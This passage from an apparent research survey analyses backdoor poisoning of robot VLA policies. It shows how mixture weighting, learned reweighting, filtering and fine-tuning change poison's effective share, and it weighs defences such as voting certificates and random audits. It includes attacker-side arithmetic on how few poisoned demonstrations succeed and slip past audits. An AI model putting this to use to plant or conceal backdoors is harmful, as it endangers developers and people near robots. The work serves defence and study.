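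Hand-set weights can be fairly mild. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja et al., 2024) compares raw shares with expert-chosen weights for 11 datasets from Open X-Embodiment. The experts raised the smallest dataset, which shows a robot routing cables, from 0.43% to 1.56%, multiplying its share by 3.6, the highest factor in the mixture. They cut the largest dataset from 40.9% to 26.8%.

A contributor can't predict how much weight a dataset will get in a training mixture. The Kuka dataset has a weight of 17.0% in Octo's mixture but 4.0% in the one used by *SPEAR-1* (2025). If 1% of Kuka's demonstrations were poisoned, their effective share would be 0.17% in Octo's mixture and 0.04% in SPEAR-1's. DROID has a weight of 35% in SPEAR-1's mixture and 10% in OpenVLA's.

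### Power-law weights

Some developers use a formula instead. With power-law weighting, dataset i gets the weight

w_i = n_i^α / Σ n_j^α

where α is an exponent here, not a poisoning rate. An exponent of 1 gives sampling in proportion to size, and an exponent of 0 gives every dataset the same weight. Values in between favour small datasets without ignoring size.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) used an exponent of 0.43 in *π0* because some tasks, such as folding laundry, were over-represented. They applied it to n, the number of timesteps, for each combination of task and robot, although the survey says they applied it to each dataset. A rare task on a rare robot could therefore gain weight even inside a large collection. Public datasets made up 9.1% of the π0 mixture, so a poisoned dataset that made up a tenth of that public data would have supplied less than 1% of the training examples.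 *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) describes a more recent mixture with an exponent of 0.5.

Suppose a mixture has one dataset of 1,000 demonstrations and ten of 100,000 each, and 20 demonstrations in the small one are poisoned. The table applies each exponent to whole datasets. The last two columns assume a training run as long as OpenVLA's.

| Exponent | Small dataset's share | Amplification | Effective share of poison | Windows from each poisoned demonstration | Updates with any poison |
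|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.002% | 600 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.99% | 10 | 0.020% | 6,000 | 33% |
| 0.43 | 1.36% | 14 | 0.027% | 8,200 | 43% |
| 0 | 9.1% | 91 | 0.18% | 55,000 | 98% |

These weights matter most if a backdoor needs a fixed fraction of the training data. Suppose it needs 0.31%, the lowest rate in the gripper attack by Xu and colleagues. If the developer samples each dataset in proportion to its size, the attacker needs about 3,100 poisoned demonstrations, three times as many as the small dataset contains. With an exponent of 0.43, the attacker would need only 228 in the small dataset, and with equal weights only 34. A small number of poisoned demonstrations can therefore be enough even under a fixed-fraction rule, if they are in a dataset that the developer samples heavily.

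How effectively extra clean data dilutes the poison depends on whether the developer enlarges existing datasets or adds new ones. If the ten large datasets each grow tenfold, the raw share of poison falls tenfold, but the effective share falls only by a factor of 2.7 with an exponent of 0.43, and doesn't fall with equal weights. If the developer instead adds 90 more datasets of 100,000 demonstrations each, the effective share falls by a factor of nine or ten whatever the exponent.

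The share also depends on what the developer treats as one dataset. Suppose the developer adds the LeRobot community collection, which has 22,900 demonstrations, to the ten large datasets. Its raw share is 2.2%. With an exponent of 0.43, it would get 5.0% as a single dataset but 64% as 481 separate datasets of equal size. A developer would probably notice a share that large but could easily miss a smaller increase.

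### Repeating the same few demonstrations

Heavier sampling, like extra epochs, shows the policy the same scenes more often without adding new ones. With equal weights, training would use each frame of a 120-frame poisoned demonstration more than 450 times. The poison's effective share rises 91-fold, but the number of updates containing poison rises only about 24-fold.

Giving existing poisoned examples more weight can turn a failed attack into a successful one. The closest direct test is in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), where the attacker increased the weight of poisoned examples in the training loss of LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images. The attack never succeeded at normal weight. Its success rate was 33% with ten times the weight, 67% with a hundred times and 100% with a thousand times. Ten times the weight was enough for another model, BLIP-2.

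In that experiment the attacker controlled the weighting, and the model wasn't a robot policy. No published robot study appears to have varied a dataset's sampling weight while keeping its poisoned demonstrations fixed. The amplification figures follow from arithmetic, but the effect of that amplification on a robot backdoor is an inference.

Work on mixing simulated and real data suggests that extra weight on a poisoned dataset might strengthen a backdoor mainly in scenes that resemble that dataset. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) examines policies that refine random noise into an action. In one test, the policy trained on about 30 samples from one domain and 3,000 from another. Early in the refinement, its output is close to an average of the two domains, and the mixing ratio affects that average. Later, the output settles on one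 domain if the policy can distinguish the two.

### Learning the weights from the loss

Choosing weights by hand gets harder as mixtures grow, so researchers have tried to learn them, using an approach that comes from language models. *DoReMi* (2023) uses a small model to find weights for different kinds of text, then trains a model up to 30 times larger with those weights. This made training on the Pile, a large text collection, 2.6 times faster.

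Hejna and colleagues adapted this method to robot data. Their starting point was group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on its worst group of data instead of on average. The groups can be whole datasets or, within one dataset, different scenes. Re-Mix solves

min_θ max_w Σ w_i [L_i(θ) − L_i(θ_ref)]

where L_i is the average loss on dataset i, θ the parameters of the policy in training, and θ_ref those of a reference policy that has finished training. The weights w_i can't be negative and add up to 1. The policy's parameters change to reduce the total, while the weights shift towards the datasets that make it largest.

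The quantity in brackets is the excess loss, which measures how far the policy lags behind the reference on each dataset. Without the reference, the method would favour whichever dataset had the highest loss, even if no policy could learn it. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) illustrates this with two datasets. On a noisy one, both policies have a loss of 0.90 and can't improve. On a learnable one, the policy has a loss of 0.60 and the reference 0.50. Weighting by plain loss would favour the noisy dataset, while weighting by excess loss favours the learnable one.

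Re-Mix first rescales each dataset's actions to a common mean and spread and sorts them into bins. It then trains the reference policy, sampling each dataset in proportion to its size and stopping before the policy memorises any of them. Next it trains a second policy while adjusting the weights after every update. Finally it averages the weights over that run and uses the averages to train the policy that will control the robot.

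| Dataset | Raw share | Expert weight | Re-Mix weight | Amplification under Re-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toto | 3.42% | 4.13% | 16.3% | 4.8 |
| Berkeley UR5 | 1.01% | 1.22% | 2.37% | 2.3 |
| Viola | 0.80% | 1.90% | 1.51% | 1.9 |
| RT-1 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% | 0.5 |
| Cable routing | 0.43% | 1.56% | 0.20% | 0.5 |

Re-Mix halved the weight of the cable-routing dataset even though it is small, probably because its actions are easy to predict. In tests on real robots, policies trained with the Re-Mix weights averaged success rates 38 percentage points higher than policies trained on the raw proportions, and 32 points higher than those trained with the expert weights. Reweighting scenes within BridgeData V2, instead of whole datasets, made no notable difference as long as the researchers kept all the data.

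Sima and colleagues reduced the compute needed for the search by using policies with only 15 million trainable parameters. They tested it on about 9,500 demonstrations in seven groups. The average success rate was 64.1% with sampling in proportion to size, 68.4% with equal weights, 70.3% with expert weights, 74.8% with Re-Mix and 76.2% with ProMix. The gap between Re-Mix and ProMix is too small to show which is better, but sampling in proportion to size did worst, so developers have a practical reason to give small datasets extra weight.

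Learned weights don't always outperform fixed ones. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) compares Re-Mix's learned weights with fixed ratios for fine-tuning Octo. On one test of following new instructions, a fixed ratio of 1:2 scored 89% and Re-Mix scored 73%. With less varied labels, Re-Mix scored slightly higher, 76% to 73%.

### Would a poisoned dataset gain weight?

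Methods that favour data with a high loss could also favour bad data. Hejna and colleagues tested a simple case by giving part of BridgeData V2 random actions and letting group distributionally robust optimisation divide the weight between this noise and normal Bridge data. The result depended on how they scaled the normal actions. The noise received 94.3% of the weight when they scaled the normal actions to a fixed range, but 15.8% when they gave them the same mean and spread as the noise.

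*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) had already found the same weakness in this kind of optimisation with individual examples. It trained classifiers on about 5,000 criminal-justice records. The robust methods were unstable and less accurate than ordinary training, but removing the 1,000 records that were hardest to fit made them stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels then made ordinary training slightly worse and the robust methods much worse. Outliers tend to have a high loss, so the robust methods give them more weight.

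Their remedy is to ignore a small fraction of the highest-loss examples in every batch. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) shows that this method can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data and has no convergence guarantee.

Excess loss protects against random noise, because neither policy can learn it, but it may give less protection against a backdoor. Coherent poisoned demonstrations are learnable, so the reference policy may have learned them before the second policy does. The poisoned dataset would then have a positive excess loss and gain weight until the second policy caught up. This wouldn't happen if the reference policy never learned the backdoor, which Re-Mix's early stopping makes more likely. Averaging the weights over training would also reduce the effect of a temporary increase.

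A few poisoned demonstrations would probably have little influence on their dataset's weight. Guessing uniformly among 256 action bins gives a loss of ln 256, or about 5.5. If the reference policy predicted the poisoned actions perfectly and the second policy guessed uniformly, 20 poisoned demonstrations in 1,000 would raise the dataset's average excess loss by 0.11. A confident wrong prediction would have a higher loss, but many timesteps in a poisoned demonstration may be ordinary movement, which would shrink the effect. A dataset made up mostly of poisoned demonstrations could gain much more weight.

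Learned weights can also amplify a small dataset for reasons unrelated to poison. Sima and colleagues found that their weights collapsed onto a single dataset unless they added a term that favours even mixtures. For fixed excess losses, this term gives each of M datasets a weight of at least

(1/M) × e^(−G/λ)

where G is the gap between the largest and smallest excess loss and λ is the strength of the term. With their setting of λ = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 and 11 datasets, the minimum is 3.3%. The dataset of 1,000 demonstrations in the earlier example would then have an amplification of at least 33, whatever it contained.

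Researchers have tested loss-based weighting on poisoned data, but only in image classifiers. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang et al., 2025) studied methods that give more weight to examples they identify as under-represented. One of these, Just Train Twice, trains a first model, repeats the examples that model got wrong, and trains a second model. With 1% of a set of face photographs poisoned, it selected 99.9% of the poisoned images for repetition, and the backdoor worked 97.7% of the time. When the researchers kept the poisoned images in the training data but did not let the method repeat them, the backdoor worked 0.3% of the time.

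The increase was smaller on a set of 4,795 bird pictures, about 48 of them poisoned, where the attack's success rate rose from 0.5% to 20.4%. A second method clusters the examples and then applies group distributionally robust optimisation to the clusters. It raised the attack's success rate on the bird pictures from 0.4% to 15.8%. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, poisoned examples have a higher loss than legitimate rare ones, so no loss threshold can select the rare examples without also selecting poisoned ones.

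These results show that reweighting can make an attack succeed when it would otherwise fail. But those methods selected individual examples or small clusters, while Re-Mix weights whole datasets, in which poisoned examples may be a small minority. No one has yet tested whether Re-Mix or ProMix would strengthen a robot backdoor.

### Caps, filters and dropped datasets

Capping the counted size of a large dataset raises the share of the others. The mixture in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* includes 116 million frames of synthetic demonstrations, but the developers count only 21 million when they calculate sampling weights. This lowers that dataset's share from about 37% to 20% and multiplies every other dataset's share by about 1.27.

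Caps can also limit a small dataset's share. When loading data for Octo, Ghosh and colleagues used at most 100 randomly chosen timesteps from each demonstration, so a contributor would gain nothing by recording much longer ones. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) describes a method that weights individual samples but clips the weights to limit how far the training distribution can shift. For example, if no weight can exceed three times the average, weighting can't more than triple a dataset's share.

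*OpenWAM* (2026) sets a budget of hours for each source and spreads it as evenly as possible over the datasets in that source. Suppose a source has a budget of 100 hours and three datasets of 10, 60 and 200 hours. The smallest keeps all 10 hours and the others keep 45 each, so the smallest dataset's share rises from 3.7% to 10%. A poisoned demonstration in the largest dataset would have less than a one-in-four chance of staying in the mixture.

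Some developers don't reweight their datasets. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) sampled evenly from about 2.4 million demonstrations after filtering, which gives every remaining dataset an amplification close to 1. The filters removed recordings that were too short, had no camera images or contained corrupted actions, so a well-recorded poisoned demonstration would pass them.

Filtering changes the effective share by the ratio

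(fraction of poisoned demonstrations kept) / (fraction of all demonstrations kept)

A filter that keeps a quarter of all demonstrations, and the same fraction of the poisoned ones, cuts 20 poisoned demonstrations to about five but leaves their share unchanged. If it keeps all 20, their share quadruples. When Hejna and colleagues used learned weights to cut a mixture to 25% of its size, they kept 72% of the Berkeley UR5 dataset but only 12% of Kuka. Poisoned demonstrations spread evenly through the UR5 data would have nearly tripled as a share of the mixture, while the share of those in the Kuka data would have halved. The policy's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so a developer would have little reason to avoid cutting a mixture this much.

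More selective filters are designed to measure whether a demonstration helps the robot. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) and *CUPID* (2025) both use influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects the finished policy. *Quality over Quantity* reports that its method removes failed demonstrations. Either method might also remove poison that damages ordinary performance. There is no clear reason either would remove a demonstration whose harm appears only with a trigger, unless the test data contains that trigger. *CUPID* also notes that scoring a whole dataset takes about as much compute as training a policy.

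Dropping a dataset removes its poison from all later training. Developers usually drop datasets to improve performance, for example to avoid the interference between robot datasets that Wang and colleagues measured. When the OpenVLA team dropped DROID, they also suggested that it might need a larger weight. If a policy has difficulty with a dataset, one developer may therefore drop it while another samples it more.

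### Small, selected datasets late in training

Many developers finish by training on a small set of good demonstrations, so each one has far more weight. Black and colleagues used as little as 5 hours of data for the simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the hardest. If each demonstration lasts 30 seconds, 5 hours contains 600 of them, and one poisoned demonstration is 0.17% of the data, about the same share as 20 had in the million-demonstration mixture with equal weights. The OpenVLA team fine-tuned on 10 to 150 demonstrations for each task, so one poisoned demonstration would make up 0.7% to 10% of the data.

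Some developers combine the stages by adding their own recordings to the main mixture. For the robot tests in Re-Mix, Hejna and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations for each of three tasks, mixed them with about 350,000 others, and gave the new demonstrations a combined weight of 5%. This weight amplified their share by a factor of well over 100, more than in the earlier example with equal weights.

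An outside contributor will find it harder to add poisoned data to these small sets, because developers often record or inspect the demonstrations themselves. Automatic retrieval could let such data in. *ReWeight* (2026) searches a large collection of human recordings for ones that resemble the robot's task, then adds as many of them as there are robot demonstrations, so outside data makes up half of the final training set. If the search returned one poisoned recording for a task with 50 robot demonstrations, that recording would be 1% of the data.

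Robot experiments have tested poison in small fine-tuning sets, but not whether poison planted in a large pool would be selected for such a set. Souly and colleagues found with Llama that placing poison late in training doesn't always help the attacker.

Clean training at the end may weaken a backdoor from an earlier stage, but it can also strengthen one. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks strengthened a backdoor in language models fine-tuned on data with less than 1% poison. The backdoor had almost never fired before the reinforcement learning, so a developer who tested a model then, even with the right trigger, could have concluded that the poison had failed. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on a robot policy.

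## How many poisoned demonstrations a defender can tolerate or detect

Even if an attack with three poisoned demonstrations fails, a better-designed attack with three might succeed. To be sure that a policy can tolerate three, a defender needs a guarantee that covers every possible attack of that size. Such guarantees, called certificates, exist for some kinds of learning. Without one, the defender has to find the poisoned demonstrations before training.

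### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) bases its certificate on voting. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every decision. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part using only the item's own contents, so adding a poisoned item doesn't move any others. Each poisoned item therefore reaches only one model and can change at most one vote. The certificate holds even if a single poisoned item gives the attacker complete control of that model.

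Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 to keep a gripper closed. Each poisoned item can turn one "closed" vote into an "open" vote, which narrows the margin by two. After 14 such changes the vote is 26 to 24, after 15 it is tied, and after 16 the gripper opens. The vote therefore tolerates 15 poisoned items if ties favour "closed" and 14 if they don't. In general, a winner with V₁ votes is safe from k poisoned items if

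V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

where V₂ is the runner-up's total. If ties favour the winner, a margin of 2k is enough.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) points out that the calculation also works on data that is already poisoned. A defender can check the vote margin at every decision without knowing the trigger, and treat a narrow margin as a warning. However, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting protects against a backdoor only if the trigger doesn't also fool unpoisoned models. The trigger word that Bühler and Schutera chose cut their unpoisoned policy's success rate almost in half, so a vote among unpoisoned policies like theirs could still go wrong.

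The defender can also put all of one contributor's data in the same part, so that each contributor affects at most one vote, however many demonstrations they upload. An attacker with fake accounts could still affect more than one. Copies of a demonstration also have to stay in the same part. If software turns one demonstration into eight versions with different robot arms and they end up in different parts, one poisoned original could change eight votes.

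Even a unanimous vote of 50 models tolerates at most 25 poisoned items, and tolerating more requires more models, each trained on less data. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificate by letting each item contribute to several models in a structured way. A much larger improvement may be impossible, because if the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is right, voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

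### Certificates for policies that learn from recordings

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied voting to offline reinforcement learning. It trained 30 or 50 policies on separate shares of the recorded runs and tested them on two Atari games and a simulated highway. The table gives the results for DQN, one of its three learning algorithms, with the tolerance averaged over all the steps in a run.

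| Environment | Poisoned runs tolerated, 30 policies | Poisoned runs tolerated, 50 policies | Score, one ordinary policy | Score, 50 policies voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9.9 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Breakout | 1.1 | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Highway | 4.4 | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |

These figures are for added runs. Replacing a clean run with a poisoned one counts as two changes, because it can affect both the part of the training data that loses a run and the part that gains one.

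In Freeway, the player moves forward most of the time, so the policies usually choose the same action. In Breakout, the paddle keeps changing direction, and the policies often disagree. A robot arm's slow reach towards an object probably resembles Freeway, while the grasp resembles Breakout. The average tolerance can be misleading because one wrong action at a critical moment may be enough for an attack to succeed. Pooling votes over four consecutive steps slightly raised the tolerance in Freeway, but it cut the Breakout score to about 15 and the Highway score to about 13.

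To certify a whole run, Wu and colleagues searched through every sequence of actions that a given amount of poison could cause. The number of sequences grows exponentially, so they had to stop after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. They also assumed that the same action always has the same result, which isn't true of a physical robot.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search by adding noise during training, so that no small group of runs can have much influence on the policy. One version of their guarantee is

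J_poisoned ≥ e^(−ε) (J_clean − bδ)

where J is the policy's expected score, b is the maximum score and δ is a small probability. The quantity ε grows with the number of poisoned runs, so the guaranteed score falls. This bound also works for continuous actions, and they tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The noise has a price even without an attack, lowering the average score there from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5.

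One paper reports that its method can guarantee at least half of the original Freeway score with 7.17% of the runs poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. But its dataset had 976 runs, while the COPA figure appears to refer to the original dataset of 121,892. If so, the method tolerates about 70 poisoned runs and COPA about 10, which is a sevenfold improvement rather than a 900-fold one. Percentages are a particularly poor measure for defenses that take a vote among models, because the number of poisoned runs they can tolerate depends on the number of models.

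### Why VLAs are harder to certify

No published certificate appears to cover poisoned demonstrations for imitation learning or VLAs. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Fifty copies of the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA would total 350 billion parameters, and all fifty would have to run before the robot could move. Even with the small networks in COPA, 1,000 steps of Breakout took 108 seconds with 50 policies, compared with 2 seconds with one.

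Ghitu and Wicker reduced the compute needed for language models by training small adapters on top of one shared model. They split 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 adapters, which vote on each tool call. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the system choose a different valid tool call. Running the adapters one after another on a single GPU raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, although enough parallel hardware could reduce this. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, because anything planted in the shared model's pretraining data would reach every adapter.

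Their method also gives a separate guarantee against targeted attacks, and this guarantee can be stronger than the one against untargeted attacks. Suppose 50 policies vote 40 to 10 between two places to put a cup, and the attacker wants a third place that has no votes. The attacker has to move 20 votes from the winner to the third place to reach a tie. If either losing place would do, moving 15 votes to the runner-up would be enough.

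Voting is also difficult with small fine-tuning datasets. Splitting the 500 demonstrations in a LIBERO suite among 50 policies would leave each with about ten, or one per task. Voting suits large mixtures better, but rare tasks remain difficult. If a task has 50 demonstrations and the defender assigns them at random among 50 policies, about 18 policies get none.

Voting is also awkward when actions are continuous. Fifty policies reaching for the same cup will produce 50 slightly different movements, so no exact movement wins a majority. Sorting actions into bins, as OpenVLA does, helps only partly, because nearly identical actions can fall into neighbouring bins and split the vote. Voting on the gripper command is easier if the only options are open and closed.

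Policies don't have to agree exactly if the robot takes the median of their actions. Suppose 51 policies each choose a sideways movement and the robot uses the middle value, the 26th. An attacker who controls ten policies can push the result no further than what was the 16th or 36th value before the attack. If the unpoisoned policies agree to within a millimetre, the error at each step is less than a millimetre. But small errors add up, and the drift attack described earlier needed only 1 millimetre per timestep. The guarantee also becomes very weak if about half of the policies pass an obstacle on the left and the rest on the right, since changing one policy's output can then switch the route.

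*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact agreement with a tolerance measured on normal runs. Its certificate applies to misleading patches placed in the scene while the robot is working, not to poisoned training data. The defence masks different regions of the camera image and accepts an action only if masking a further region barely changes it. On a real arm, a patch cut π0.5's success rate from 90% to 40%, and the defence raised it to 60%. Only three of the ten trials both succeeded and had every action certified.

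The proof makes no assumption about how the policy was trained, so it should also apply to a backdoor with a small visual trigger, however many poisoned demonstrations planted it, though Lu and colleagues didn't test this. The proof wouldn't cover a trigger word or a starting pose. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also searches for a small image region that causes abnormal behaviour. It made visual backdoors succeed less often without retraining the policy, but it offers no comparable guarantee.

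### The arithmetic of random audits

A defender can instead inspect demonstrations before training. Bühler and Schutera call it an important open question how few poisoned demonstrations an auditor can detect, and how that number changes as datasets grow and become more varied. Part of the answer is simple probability. If an auditor inspects n of N demonstrations at random, and k of the N are poisoned, the chance of including at least one is approximately

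1 − (1 − n/N)^k

The table applies this to a mixture of a million demonstrations.

| Poisoned demonstrations | Chance that an audit of 10,000 includes one | Audit size for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 632,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 259,000 |
| 250 | 92% | 11,900 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 300 |

Watching 10,000 demonstrations at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours. An audit of that size would probably include some poisoned demonstrations if the mixture contained 250, but usually none if it contained only three or ten, which might be enough for a simple backdoor.

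The auditor also has to recognise a poisoned demonstration on seeing it. If that happens with probability q, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − qn/N)^k. With 250 poisoned demonstrations and an audit of 10,000, the chance of detection is 92% if the auditor recognises every poisoned demonstration, 71% if they recognise half, and 22% if they recognise a tenth. An arm that ignores its instruction and carries off another object should be fairly obvious, but a gripper that opens too early may look like an ordinary mistake.

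When training weights give a poisoned dataset more influence on the policy, auditors can improve their chances of finding the poison by sampling demonstrations with the same weights. In the earlier example with ten large datasets and one small one, 20 of the small dataset's 1,000 demonstrations were poisoned. An audit of 10,000 demonstrations chosen uniformly at random has an 18% chance of including at least one poisoned demonstration. If the audit uses power-law weights with an exponent of 0.43, about 136 of the 10,000 come from the small dataset, and the chance rises to about 95%.

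A defender who finds one poisoned demonstration may be able to expose the rest by checking everything from the same contributor. This requires reliable records of who supplied each demonstration, including those that have passed through several mixtures.

### Automatic filters

Software can check every demonstration, but it may miss poisoned ones or reject too much clean data. Zhou and colleagues tested two simple filters on three types of poisoned demonstration. Both filters compared one feature of the recorded movements. One used a fixed threshold, and the other grouped the demonstrations into clusters and removed the smaller clusters.

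With a suitable threshold, the first filter perfectly separated two of the three types of poisoned demonstrations from the clean ones, and so did clustering. Both methods missed every example of the third type, yet their reported accuracy on it was 82.5%. This figure is consistent with a test on 47 clean and 10 poisoned demonstrations, where labeling every demonstration clean would give 82.5% accuracy.

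A much stricter threshold caught six of the ten difficult examples but also rejected 20 of the 47 clean ones. At that rate, it would reject over 400,000 clean demonstrations in a mixture of a million. A filter that wrongly flagged only 1% of clean demonstrations would still flag about 10,000. If the mixture contained three poisoned demonstrations and the filter caught them all, roughly one in every 3,300 flagged demonstrations would be poisoned.

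The test also made clustering easier than it would be in a large mixture, because about one demonstration in six was poisoned, and that many could form a cluster of their own. Two or three poisoned demonstrations might not form a separate cluster, especially among recordings from many rooms and robots. Clustering always produces a smallest group, even when all the data is clean, and removing that group could discard a rare but useful way of doing the task.

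### How the defender's task changes as the dataset grows

If an attack needs a fixed fraction of the data, random audits work well. An attacker who needs 1% has to plant 10,000 demonstrations in a million, and an audit of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An audit of 300 is also enough for a dataset of ten million. Developers could also limit each contributor's share of the training examples. Training models on separate parts of the data and having them vote would add little, because each part would contain about the same fraction of poison as the whole dataset, and most of the models could learn the backdoor.

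If the attack needs a constant number of poisoned demonstrations, an auditor has to inspect more data as the dataset grows. For a 95% chance of including at least one of ten poisoned demonstrations, the auditor has to inspect about 259,000 demonstrations in a million, or 2.6 million in ten million. Voting, however, can tolerate more poisoned demonstrations as the dataset grows. If each policy needs 20,000 demonstrations to work properly, a million are enough for 50 policies, which together tolerate at most 25 poisoned demonstrations. Ten million are enough for 500 policies, which tolerate at most 250.

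An experiment by Ghitu and Wicker suggests that splitting the data can help even beyond the certified limit. They poisoned 10% of the data for training language models on human preferences, then compared a single model trained on all the data with a vote among 20 models, each trained on about a twentieth of it. In the single model's worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against that model and 5.7% of the time against the vote. Each of the 20 models had about the same share of poison as the single model but only a twentieth as many poisoned examples, which gives some support to the view that the count matters. But each also had less data overall, which could have weakened the attack too.

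If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned demonstrations per task, the chance of detection rises with the number of tasks the attacker targets. Suppose a mixture has a million demonstrations across 5,000 tasks. If an attacker poisons one demonstration in every task, a random audit of 10,000 demonstrations will include about 50 of the 5,000 poisoned ones. If the attacker poisons only one demonstration in a single task, the same audit has a 99% chance of missing it.

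The defender could instead check every demonstration of the most dangerous tasks. If 20 of the 5,000 tasks involve knives or hot liquids, that means inspecting 4,000 demonstrations, fewer than in the random audit. Backdoors sometimes spread between similar tasks, so the defender would also have to check tasks that closely resemble the dangerous ones.
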